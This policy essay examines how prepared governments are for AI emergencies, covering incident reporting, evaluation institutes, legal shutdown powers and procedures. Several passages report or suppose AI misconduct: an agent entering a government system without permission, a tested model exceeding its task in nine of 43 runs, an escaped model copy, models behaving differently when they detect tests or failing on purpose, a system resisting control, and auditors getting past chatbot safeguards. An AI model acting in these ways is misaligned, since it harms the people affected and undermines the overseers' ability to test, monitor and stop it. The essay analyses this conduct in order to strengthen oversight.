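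A shared severity scale also takes time to develop. In nuclear power, the International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, so that an official who knows no physics can tell how serious an event is. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster. Even with the scale in place, ratings could lag behind events. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 and took a month to raise the rating to 7.

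AI has no such scale in general use, though one could have helped the staff at Services Australia. If OpenAI's email had carried a rating that meant "an AI agent entered a government system without permission", a junior analyst could have escalated it without first deciding whether it was important. Agreeing on the levels requires comparing many past incidents, and voluntary reports and the new laws are only starting to build a routine record of them.

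### Noise and concealment

One objection to mandatory reporting is that companies will report everything to protect themselves, and officials will miss the important cases. This has happened with data breaches. When a 72-hour reporting rule for breaches of personal data took effect across Europe in May 2018, the British regulator began getting about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they did not need to file a report.

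That amount of noise is annoying but manageable, and the callers sorted out much of it by talking to somebody who knew the rules. AI incidents could produce far more, because automated monitors can flag thousands of odd actions a day. Regulators can limit the volume by asking for immediate notice only of a short list of events, such as weights leaving the company or an agent entering somebody else's system. Everything else can go into a monthly file. If an urgent line also receives routine reports, somebody will end up checking it only once a day, as with the inbox at Services Australia.

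Concealment worries me less as an argument against reporting than as a guide to how the rules should work.

A company that expects punishment for each incident has a reason to define "incident" narrowly, delay acknowledging that it has discovered one, or avoid searching its old logs. Uber hid a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people for about a year, although US state laws already required companies to disclose such breaches. A court later convicted Uber's former security chief over the cover-up.

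Australia is considering measures that conflict with each other. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review recommending timely reporting also led the government to examine a "failure to prevent" offence. A company lawyer who read both proposals might advise disclosing as little as possible, as late as possible. The country's rules on ransom payments offer a solution, because they restrict what agencies may do with a company's report and when anyone can use it as evidence against the company. Lawmakers could give AI companies similar protection for prompt reports and keep the penalties for late or false ones.

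The protection should not extend to the incident itself. Prosecutors should still be able to use other evidence to prove that a company was reckless, just as the FAA's promise to pilots does not cover accidents. Victims can also expose a company that stays silent, as Hugging Face did in July by publishing first. But some victims never notice an incident, so a regulator would also need the right to inspect a company's logs, and would need people who can understand them.

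## Evaluation teams and public technical staff

The right to inspect an AI company's logs is of little use to a regulator whose staff cannot interpret them. In the escaped-copy case, officials at hour ten also needed someone to tell them what the model could do. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation team runs these tests and explains the results to the people who must act on them.

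An evaluation team needs researchers who know frontier models, some with security clearances to handle secret intelligence. It needs computers that a model cannot escape during testing, a stock of tests, and agreements with companies that let it examine their models. It also needs a good reputation, because a minister has to believe the team's finding before shutting down a company's main product, and the company will probably dispute it.

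### From one researcher to a hundred

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best evidence of how long it takes to build this capacity. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Camrose, 2023). Two months later it named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement, describes a body modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with the same freedom to act and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. There was no emergency, but few small government teams ever get more money or political support, so the time it took is a reasonable guide to how long other teams would need.

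Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher in the department, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. The table shows how the team changed after that, using the Frontier AI Taskforce's two reports (2023), the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) and the latest annual report of the parent department, DSIT.

| Date | Time since Hogarth arrived | What the team had |
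|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | None | One researcher |
| 7 September 2023 | 11 weeks | Researchers with 50 years' experience between them |
| 30 October 2023 | 18 weeks | 150 years' experience and 11 partner organisations |
| March 2024 | Nearly 9 months | A first test of a frontier model before its release |
| May 2024 | 11 months | More than 30 technical researchers and the first published results |
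| Spring 2026 | Under 3 years | More than 100 technical staff and more than 30 models tested |

The early rows make progress look faster than it was. The total years of experience rose whenever somebody signed a contract, but in week 18 the taskforce was still preparing ten-minute demonstrations for the AI summit at Bletchley Park. It needed about another 18 weeks before it could test an unreleased model.

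Even this pace was possible because the taskforce, like the RECOVERY trial, could redirect specialists whom others had trained. One early partner, ARC Evals (now METR), had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the taskforce existed. The first research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford.

It is harder to say when the institute's findings first changed a decision. Companies use them to strengthen safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at about 40-fold, though the testers could still get past every system they tried. Companies have their own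 reasons to repair their safeguards, so the institute probably deserves only part of the credit. Strengthening safeguards is also a much smaller decision than holding back a model, which the institute has no power to order.

### How long each part takes

The estimates below draw mainly on the British record. The last column lists what a government could try if a crisis had already begun.

| Part | Estimated build time | Shortcut in a crisis |
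|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 3 months for a first group, about a year for 30 | Borrow them from companies, universities and nonprofits |
| Security clearances | Often more than 6 months each | Use people who already have them |
| Secure computers | 2 months to improve an existing system, nearly 2 years for a supercomputer | Work on the developer's machines |
| Tests | Days to install published software, months to write new tests | Ask another institute |
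| Access to models | About 9 months from the companies' promise to the first test | Order it, if the law allows |
| Reputation | Years | None |

The taskforce said its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government. It could not match the companies' pay, so it appealed to the researchers' sense of mission. It recruited several dozen people this way in a year, but a government that needed them within days would have to rely on whoever was available.

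Security clearances add to the wait. In the United States, a top-secret clearance has often taken more than half a year. A team can reduce this delay by hiring from the intelligence agencies. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the AI Security Institute. Few people know both AI and intelligence as Beaumont does, so a team will usually have some members who understand the model and others who are cleared to read the intelligence.

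Even an experienced institute's test computers were not secure enough. In 2026 UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers gave the model internet access, as was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

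The AI Security Institute reported the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could not resume most of the work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and the repairs made by then were only the first phase. If a crisis had begun in August, officials would have had to do without these tests or run them in a setup that the institute had just judged unsafe. A team assembled in a week would be more likely to let a model out by accident, and it might be testing that model because it was dangerous.

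Large computers take longer to obtain. In October 2023 the taskforce was looking forward to using Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened 21 months later. A team can rent machines in the meantime, but a developer may reasonably refuse to let its model weights leave its own machines.

Test software is the easiest part to copy. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, free of charge in May 2024 and published more of its testing software in June 2026. A new team could install all of it in a day or two. But the most sensitive tests have to stay secret, because a developer's next model might learn the answers from a published version. Another government would share those tests only with people it trusted.

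Access depends on the companies' goodwill, and sometimes on other governments. Several companies promised the taskforce early access in June 2023, but in October it was still working out the arrangements. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the September 2026 release was the first Anthropic had made without submitting the model to the institute. Only a set of US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The relationship survived, since in October the company and the institute published parallel investigations of the August incident. But if a copy of Mythos 5.1 had escaped that September, the British team responding might have had no experience with the model, despite having tested earlier ones in the series.

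### The American centre

In November 2025 CNAS warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the US government was "playing catch-up". It recommended making CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, the government's lead agency on AI risks and funding it properly. It also expected voluntary information sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness.

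Over the following year, the centre lost two directors. Collin Burns left in April after less than a week. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, he was pushed out because of his earlier work at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also acting director.

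The centre's mandate is to develop standards and methods for testing AI models and to assess their cybersecurity risks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, used an export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, but the centre did not play a leading role in those events. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

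If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI's review of its own agents' old logs, at more than $500,000 a day, would use up that budget in under three weeks.

ABC News reports that some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A short route to the president could help in an emergency. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" in a job notice for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. But UK AISI publishes results, which outsiders can use to judge whether to believe the next one. The American centre has stopped publishing results, which makes it harder for the public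 or a court to trust a finding it announces in a crisis.

The problem extends beyond one agency. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, was absent from the government's latest AI security project. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for Washington to start rebuilding its expertise now. The NSA's classified testing makes the United States better equipped than the centre's budget suggests, but hardly anyone outside government can tell by how much.

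### Why the capacity decays

An evaluation team that stopped work for a year could not resume with the same tests. Tests saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is stronger. When UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, models still struggled in some areas, and the institute was only beginning to focus on agents. Two years later it was testing whether agents could move through a network.

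Harder tests also cost more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An agent given more computing time can try more approaches, so a team with a fixed budget may fall further behind each year even if it keeps all its staff.

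Some technical staff will leave, because companies pay more and have the newest models. The American centre has lost staff as well as directors. People also move from companies to government, as Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, did from OpenAI. A government can therefore refill a team, but a newcomer does not know why a predecessor rejected last year's version of a test.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic uses tools that read some of a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes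 the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. An escaped copy running on rented machines would have less reason to suspect a test, so it might behave worse. A model could also hide an ability by failing tests on purpose. Evaluators who can see only a model's answers are unlikely to notice either problem, so they increasingly need access to its internal activity, which requires a closer arrangement with the developer.

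The problem also affects the monitoring of models in use. Developers often have a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block harmful steps. UK AISI has tracked the properties that make such monitoring work. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. After an incident, investigators rely on the same records of actions and reasoning to work out what happened.

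### What auditors found with ordinary accounts

Useful testing does not always require a specialist institute. In spring 2026, staff at GAO, Congress's audit agency, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the chatbots produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the auditors got around them with common techniques. The auditors then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

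The auditors needed no agreement with the companies and little knowledge of how the models work. They patiently checked whether a plan would work in practice, which an AI specialist might do badly. GAO also has an audience in Congress, where a senator plans a hearing in January, according to Carey (2026), in *GAO*.

GAO said the information was not new and the chatbots only assembled it faster, in hours instead of weeks or months. The results were also slow to come out. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. In an emergency, a similar team could probably tell officials within a day or two whether a determined amateur can get past a product's safeguards. That would help officials decide whether to suspend a chatbot that people were misusing. It would not help much with an escaped copy, which runs without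 those safeguards, or with a model that the public cannot use.

### What a test can settle in an emergency

Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or another day of computing.

The same holds for how a model tends to behave. Suppose it does something harmful in a fraction *p* of independent runs. The chance that it never does so in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team whose only evidence is *n* runs without the harmful behavior can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

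| Runs with no harmful behaviour | Highest rate that the result leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

UK AISI saw harmful behaviour in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a team with time for only five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day could still do plenty of damage if only one action in a thousand were harmful, so a team needs automated tests ready to run in large numbers. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which is becoming harder to rely on.

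Evaluators cannot find out everything officials want to know about a stolen model by testing. They can examine the original weights, but the thief may have trained the copy further, and they cannot learn from the original where the copy is or what it is doing. They can usually give officials a lower limit on how dangerous the model is, and officials may have to act on that.

### Borrowed, hired and resident evaluators

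The quickest way to get expertise is to borrow staff from AI companies. In a crisis, the developer's staff would know the model best, and no outsider could match their knowledge within days. But they would have reasons to play down the danger, including to protect their reputations and, often, the value of their shares. Staff from a rival company would be more suspicious, but they would know less about the model and might learn trade secrets that help their employer. One workable arrangement is for the developer's staff to operate the model while someone with no stake in the company chooses the tests and interprets the results.

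Britain manages conflicts of interest by applying its normal policy to recruits and restricting which jobs they can take when they leave. The dismissal of Burns shows the harm in treating a company background as disqualifying. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, so a government that excludes everyone with that background will have very few candidates.

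Private evaluators are a middle option. The taskforce signed up its 11 partners in 18 weeks, and some of them had already tested frontier models. But a private evaluator may depend on the developers it tests for income. Even one that takes no money from them needs their permission to access the next model, and could lose it after a harsh report. The taskforce justified its own existence by saying that, without a neutral tester, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Governments could reduce evaluators' dependence on developers by funding them directly and guaranteeing their access to models. Signing contracts in advance would avoid negotiations over fees and liability during a crisis.

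Placing public evaluators inside the companies would save the most time. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed resident inspectors like those in the nuclear industry, and the plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November 2026 also includes evaluators inside labs. A resident would know the unreleased models, the staff and the computer systems before anything went wrong, much as examiners knew their banks before the 2009 stress tests. She could therefore start testing an escaped model at hour ten without delay.

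A resident evaluator may come to see things as the company does. She eats lunch with its engineers, relies on them for help and may hope to work there one day. The US nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, partly for this reason. An AI evaluator might need to move more often because there are so few companies and they pay so well, but each move loses some of the familiarity that makes a posting useful. Postings could be longer if a core team in government checked the residents' work. The government would also need the power to send someone back in if the company asked a resident to leave, which a voluntary agreement does not provide.

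## Legal powers and rehearsed procedures for stopping a system

A government that lacks the legal power to send an evaluator back into an AI company could pass a law granting it, perhaps within a week. Passing a law does not require chips, shielded rooms or scarce engineers, so the claim that oversight capacities must exist before a crisis is hardest to defend for legal powers.

### Laws written in a hurry

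President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to royal assent in six days in March 2020, although it had 102 sections and 29 schedules. The House of Commons dealt with all of it in one day.

Both laws built on earlier work. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act, according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's essay on how advocates could prepare for an AI crisis. British officials adapted an influenza bill they had drafted after a 2016 pandemic exercise. Their influenza plans poorly predicted how many masks the country would need, but the draft law carried over well because the legal wording for closing a school is much the same for any virus.

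Having a law drafted before a crisis does not guarantee that it will pass quickly. In March 2020, a US commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software update. Congress took until March 2022 to pass an incident-reporting law that drew heavily on those recommendations. The hack had caused no visible destruction or injuries, and an AI failure that only its developer can see might create just as little urgency.

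Officials later misapplied both emergency laws. One section of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used it to secretly collect the phone records of many millions of Americans, and a leak exposed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised this. In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. The Act gave police powers over people who might be infectious, but officers had used it against people who were merely breaking lockdown rules.

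Ministers used a 1984 public health law, which Parliament had updated in 2008, rather than the Coronavirus Act to order people in England to stay at home. Parliament did not vote on the order until May. The most drastic power of the pandemic therefore existed before the pandemic began.

When a legislature hurries, it mostly gives up scrutiny. Members have no time to ask how a police officer will read a clause, and they vote for powers whose full extent they may learn only years later. Hurrying also favours text that is already drafted, which may be available because an earlier legislature had good reasons to reject it. The record suggests that a frightened parliament could pass a law against a dangerous AI system in a week or two, and that the law would be usable but poorly targeted. Even six days would be far too slow for the official in the escaped-copy case, who needs the power at hour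 sixteen.

### Who could order a stop today

The table shows the most direct legal routes to stopping a model in four places.

| Place | Route | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, or a court warrant if someone has used the computers in a crime | No federal statute written for stopping a model |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers may use them only if ordinary law is too weak or too slow |
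| European Union | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, under the AI Act | Unclear reach over models that a company uses only internally |
| China | Regulators can suspend a public generative AI service, under rules from 2023 | The rules do not cover models that the public cannot use |

American experts disagree about how much existing law allows. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already make companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the result better and cheaper. The simplest version would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. A reader pointed out on the project's blog that no federal statute mentions training runs or limits on what a model can do, so an agency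 would have to stretch an older law to cover them.

A president might try to stop an AI system under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows restrictions on dealings with foreign parties during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Part of the Court's reasoning was that no earlier president had used it to impose them. No president has used it to stop a training run either. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct materials and facilities towards national defence. A court might accept that chips count as materials, but an official relying on the Act could not be sure of that.

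The police have a better route against an escaped copy on rented American machines, because a break-in has probably occurred. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' code from hundreds of private computers without telling the owners first. The provider can also suspend the account under its contract with the customer, which requires no public power. Neither route helps if the computers are abroad and the provider there refuses to act.

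The Civil Contingencies Act lets British ministers act quickly when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Their regulations would lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approved them, and would expire after 30 days even if approved. Ministers did not use the Act even for COVID-19, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models date from August 2026. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the developer, so an order to a data centre would have to come from a national authority or court.

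In China, developers must register public-facing models and pass security assessments before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The country's cybersecurity law also allows temporary limits on communications in a given area during a major incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Officials in Beijing could probably get a Chinese company to stop a model with a telephone call, regardless of their formal legal powers.

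In all four places, officials have clearer powers to stop a public product than to stop a model that only its developer uses, like the one in the escaped-copy case.

### What happened in June 2026

The United States has already stopped two frontier models by using export controls, which were meant for something else. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on 10 June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive wanted governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems. Two days later, the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released a little over a week before, because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. Masnick (2026) writes that a jailbreak triggered the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tipped off the government.

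The directive concerned foreign use of the models but in practice took them away from everyone, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The department never explained the controls to the company, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

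This went well as a test of speed. A government wanted two models off the market, and they were gone by the end of a Friday. But it was an easy case, because Anthropic cooperated and few businesses could have come to depend on models less than two weeks old. The process after the order was weak. The government stated no reason that the company could respond to, there was no published standard for it to meet, and it took 18 days to get the models back on the market.

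### Powers drafted in advance

One remedy for hurried drafting is to write the text in advance. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt once a crisis makes them willing to act. Negotiators would settle the scope and main obligations beforehand and divide the text into parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency. The agreements would rely on existing enforcement bodies.

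Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. The United States led the writing of a full draft years before a deal was politically possible. This supports drafting early, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, because the first proposals dated from 2009 and no one needed the amendment within days.

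Part of an AI treaty also has to be put in place before a crisis. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Diplomats could sign the text in a day, but inspectors would still need records of where the chips are.

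Chatham House wants domestic contingency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily limit what a system does. Like the pressure limits at the Macondo well, an agreed trigger lets people decide what to do before they are tired and frightened. A trigger can also go out of date, as the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations did. Lawmakers could partly avoid this by basing triggers on events instead of measurements. For example, a developer's weights running on somebody else's computers will still be a good reason to act in 2030, whatever models can do by then.

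The most detailed plan for American legislation comes from Anthropic, a company that it would regulate. In June 2026, Amodei described political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

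Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes powers that would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release, which would close the gap that all four legal systems share. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, so that its decisions were not arbitrary or secret. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, and thinks it received less attention than it deserved.

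David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but startups cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also thinks the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

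Sacks is right about fixed costs. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would close a company with $40 million in revenue but hardly affect one with $50 billion. How much this counts against the plan depends on who has to comply. A law that applied only to the few frontier developers would spare the startups, but it would also miss a small company with a dangerous model. The objection is much weaker against the power to stop a system, because that power costs a company almost nothing until somebody uses it. Congress could pass that part of the plan alone.

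The plan also has critics who want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf and Sacks both distrust the plan's source, for opposite reasons. Legislators can address that concern by getting the text from someone else, which is another reason to start before a crisis, when they have time to do so.

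No such law exists yet. The September accord between President Trump and six AI companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill they pass will still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

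### Why procedures take longer than statutes

The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update in December 2024, and comments closed two months later. In November 2026, Matthews still described the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The plan creates no new powers, yet its update had been a draft for almost two years, compared with the six days the UK Parliament took to pass the Coronavirus Act.

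A plan takes a long time to put in place because it commits particular people to specific tasks. Under the American draft, the FBI leads the investigation and CISA helps the victims. Each assignment settles a question that two agencies might prefer to leave open. The people named then have to learn their duties.

Australia's crisis framework assigns each hazard to a minister and a department, but it has no category for AI. The nearest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines by harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler in Open Forum, argues that this definition does not fit a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon, since nobody has breached any system. Officials would be unsure who should lead the response and would invite the wrong people to meetings about it.

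The Medicare breach did fit the cyber definition, but officials still took days to grasp what they were dealing with. A new category would therefore not be enough without the other measures Grundy and Sadler propose. They want officials to meet AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis, agree who can authorise each kind of restriction, and work out what else would fail if a model were switched off.

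China has gone furthest in written policy. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines for AI providers, issued that September, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues judge that preparedness mechanisms "remain underdeveloped", and that the rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They suggest requiring developers to commit in advance to specific measures they will take when a model crosses a danger threshold.

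The right procedure also depends on whether an AI system is resisting it. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as trading agents that interact too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system is trying to stay out of control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset easily, like the halts on a stock exchange. A system that is resisting control would adapt to a fixed response, so in those cases he wants officials to escalate deliberately and check the effect of each step.

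| Severity | Accident | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing |
| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting off power and other critical infrastructure |

Companies could install the circuit-breakers in the top row now with little political difficulty, but the large-scale power cut in the bottom right-hand cell would itself kill people. Gruetzemacher argues that stockpiling food and medicine makes a government more willing to order a shutdown, since it can expect to survive the consequences. On a smaller scale, an AI model used for hospital scheduling is easier to switch off if the hospital has practised working without it. Legislation cannot replace this preparation, which each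 organisation has to do for itself.

Even a simple chain of command can fail. Suppose a shutdown needs five people, each of whom has a 90% chance of answering the phone within an hour. The chance that all five answer is only 59% (0.9⁵ = 0.59). If each has a deputy who is just as easy to reach, the chance of reaching someone for every role rises to 95%. This assumes that absences are unrelated, but many people are away at the same time during holidays such as Christmas. Deputies are easy to appoint, but they also need training.

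According to Gruetzemacher's summary, RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Drills can test whether either exists. In June 2024 CISA held the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, a four-hour discussion with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It held a second exercise in September and published a playbook in January 2025. Agreeing on how companies could voluntarily share information took seven months, and the playbook gives nobody the power to stop a system.

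RAND's simulated emergencies in Washington and Europe were also tabletop discussions. Such exercises can show that two ministers each expect the other to decide, but not whether a data centre's staff can isolate one customer's machines without cutting off a hospital's, or how long it takes to stop every copy of a model that runs at a dozen sites. The oil industry learned how fast it could cap a well by practising on the seabed. An equivalent for AI would be an unannounced order to shut down a real but unimportant model at every site and then prove that it had stopped.

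### The case against standing powers

If officials can use a power within an hour, they can also misuse it that quickly. Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency, or used them against people who had nothing to do with it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it in place for almost two years. Within weeks of the declaration, police used it to put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit.

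Internet shutdowns are the closest precedent for an AI shutdown, and their record is bad. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 of them in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests or elections. Millions of people now get information and advice from a few AI models. A government that could switch one off might do so because the model gave unwelcome answers about the president, and would surely cite national security. The threat alone could persuade a company to change the answers without the public ever knowing.

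This worry was no longer hypothetical in June, when the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The jailbreak may well have justified the controls. But without published reasons, an outsider cannot tell a safety measure from a punishment, and that is damaging even if the officials acted in good faith.

Expiry dates are the usual safeguard on emergency powers, but they work unevenly. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lapsed after two years, as planned. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. A legislature can also lose its power to end an emergency. In 1976 Congress gave itself the right to end a national emergency by a majority vote, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes ineffective without the president's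 signature. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

Time limits are safer when they apply to each order as well as to the law. An order to stop a model might lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, so officials would have to keep justifying the shutdown. Chatham House likewise wants judicial limits and strict transparency for any contingency power.

Courts can move quickly enough if the law requires it. When Congress created the power to wind down large financial firms in 2010, it gave a federal judge 24 hours to rule if the firm objects. Because an escaped model may be impossible to recover, an AI law could instead allow the shutdown first and require a hearing within a day. If the shutdown proved to be a mistake, the model could be restarted. For the hearing to be more than a formality, the judge would need independent technical advice.

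Rules that apply to every company are harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could not use a general limit on computing power to punish one company, whereas case-by-case judgements of risk leave more room for malice. An order to stop one dangerous model is more open to this abuse because it has to target a particular company.

In June the lack of a clear power did not restrain the government, which used another law that required no explanation. A narrow statute that involved a judge and set a deadline would be an improvement, provided Congress also barred officials from using export controls to get around it. None of this would remove the danger, and officials would probably use a clear power more often than a doubtful one.

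## Whether a crisis, or AI itself, could supply what is missing

A frightened legislature can pass a shutdown law within weeks. If the other oversight capacities could also be developed after a crisis begins, governments and companies would have little reason to pay for them now. There are two serious arguments that they could be. One is that a disaster would make governments willing to agree and spend, and the other is that AI agents would do years of work in days.

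### Agreement after visible harm

In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues start from a deadlock. The United States has no incentive to restrict its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than strict rules for it. Better-designed summits would not help, because the governments want different things.

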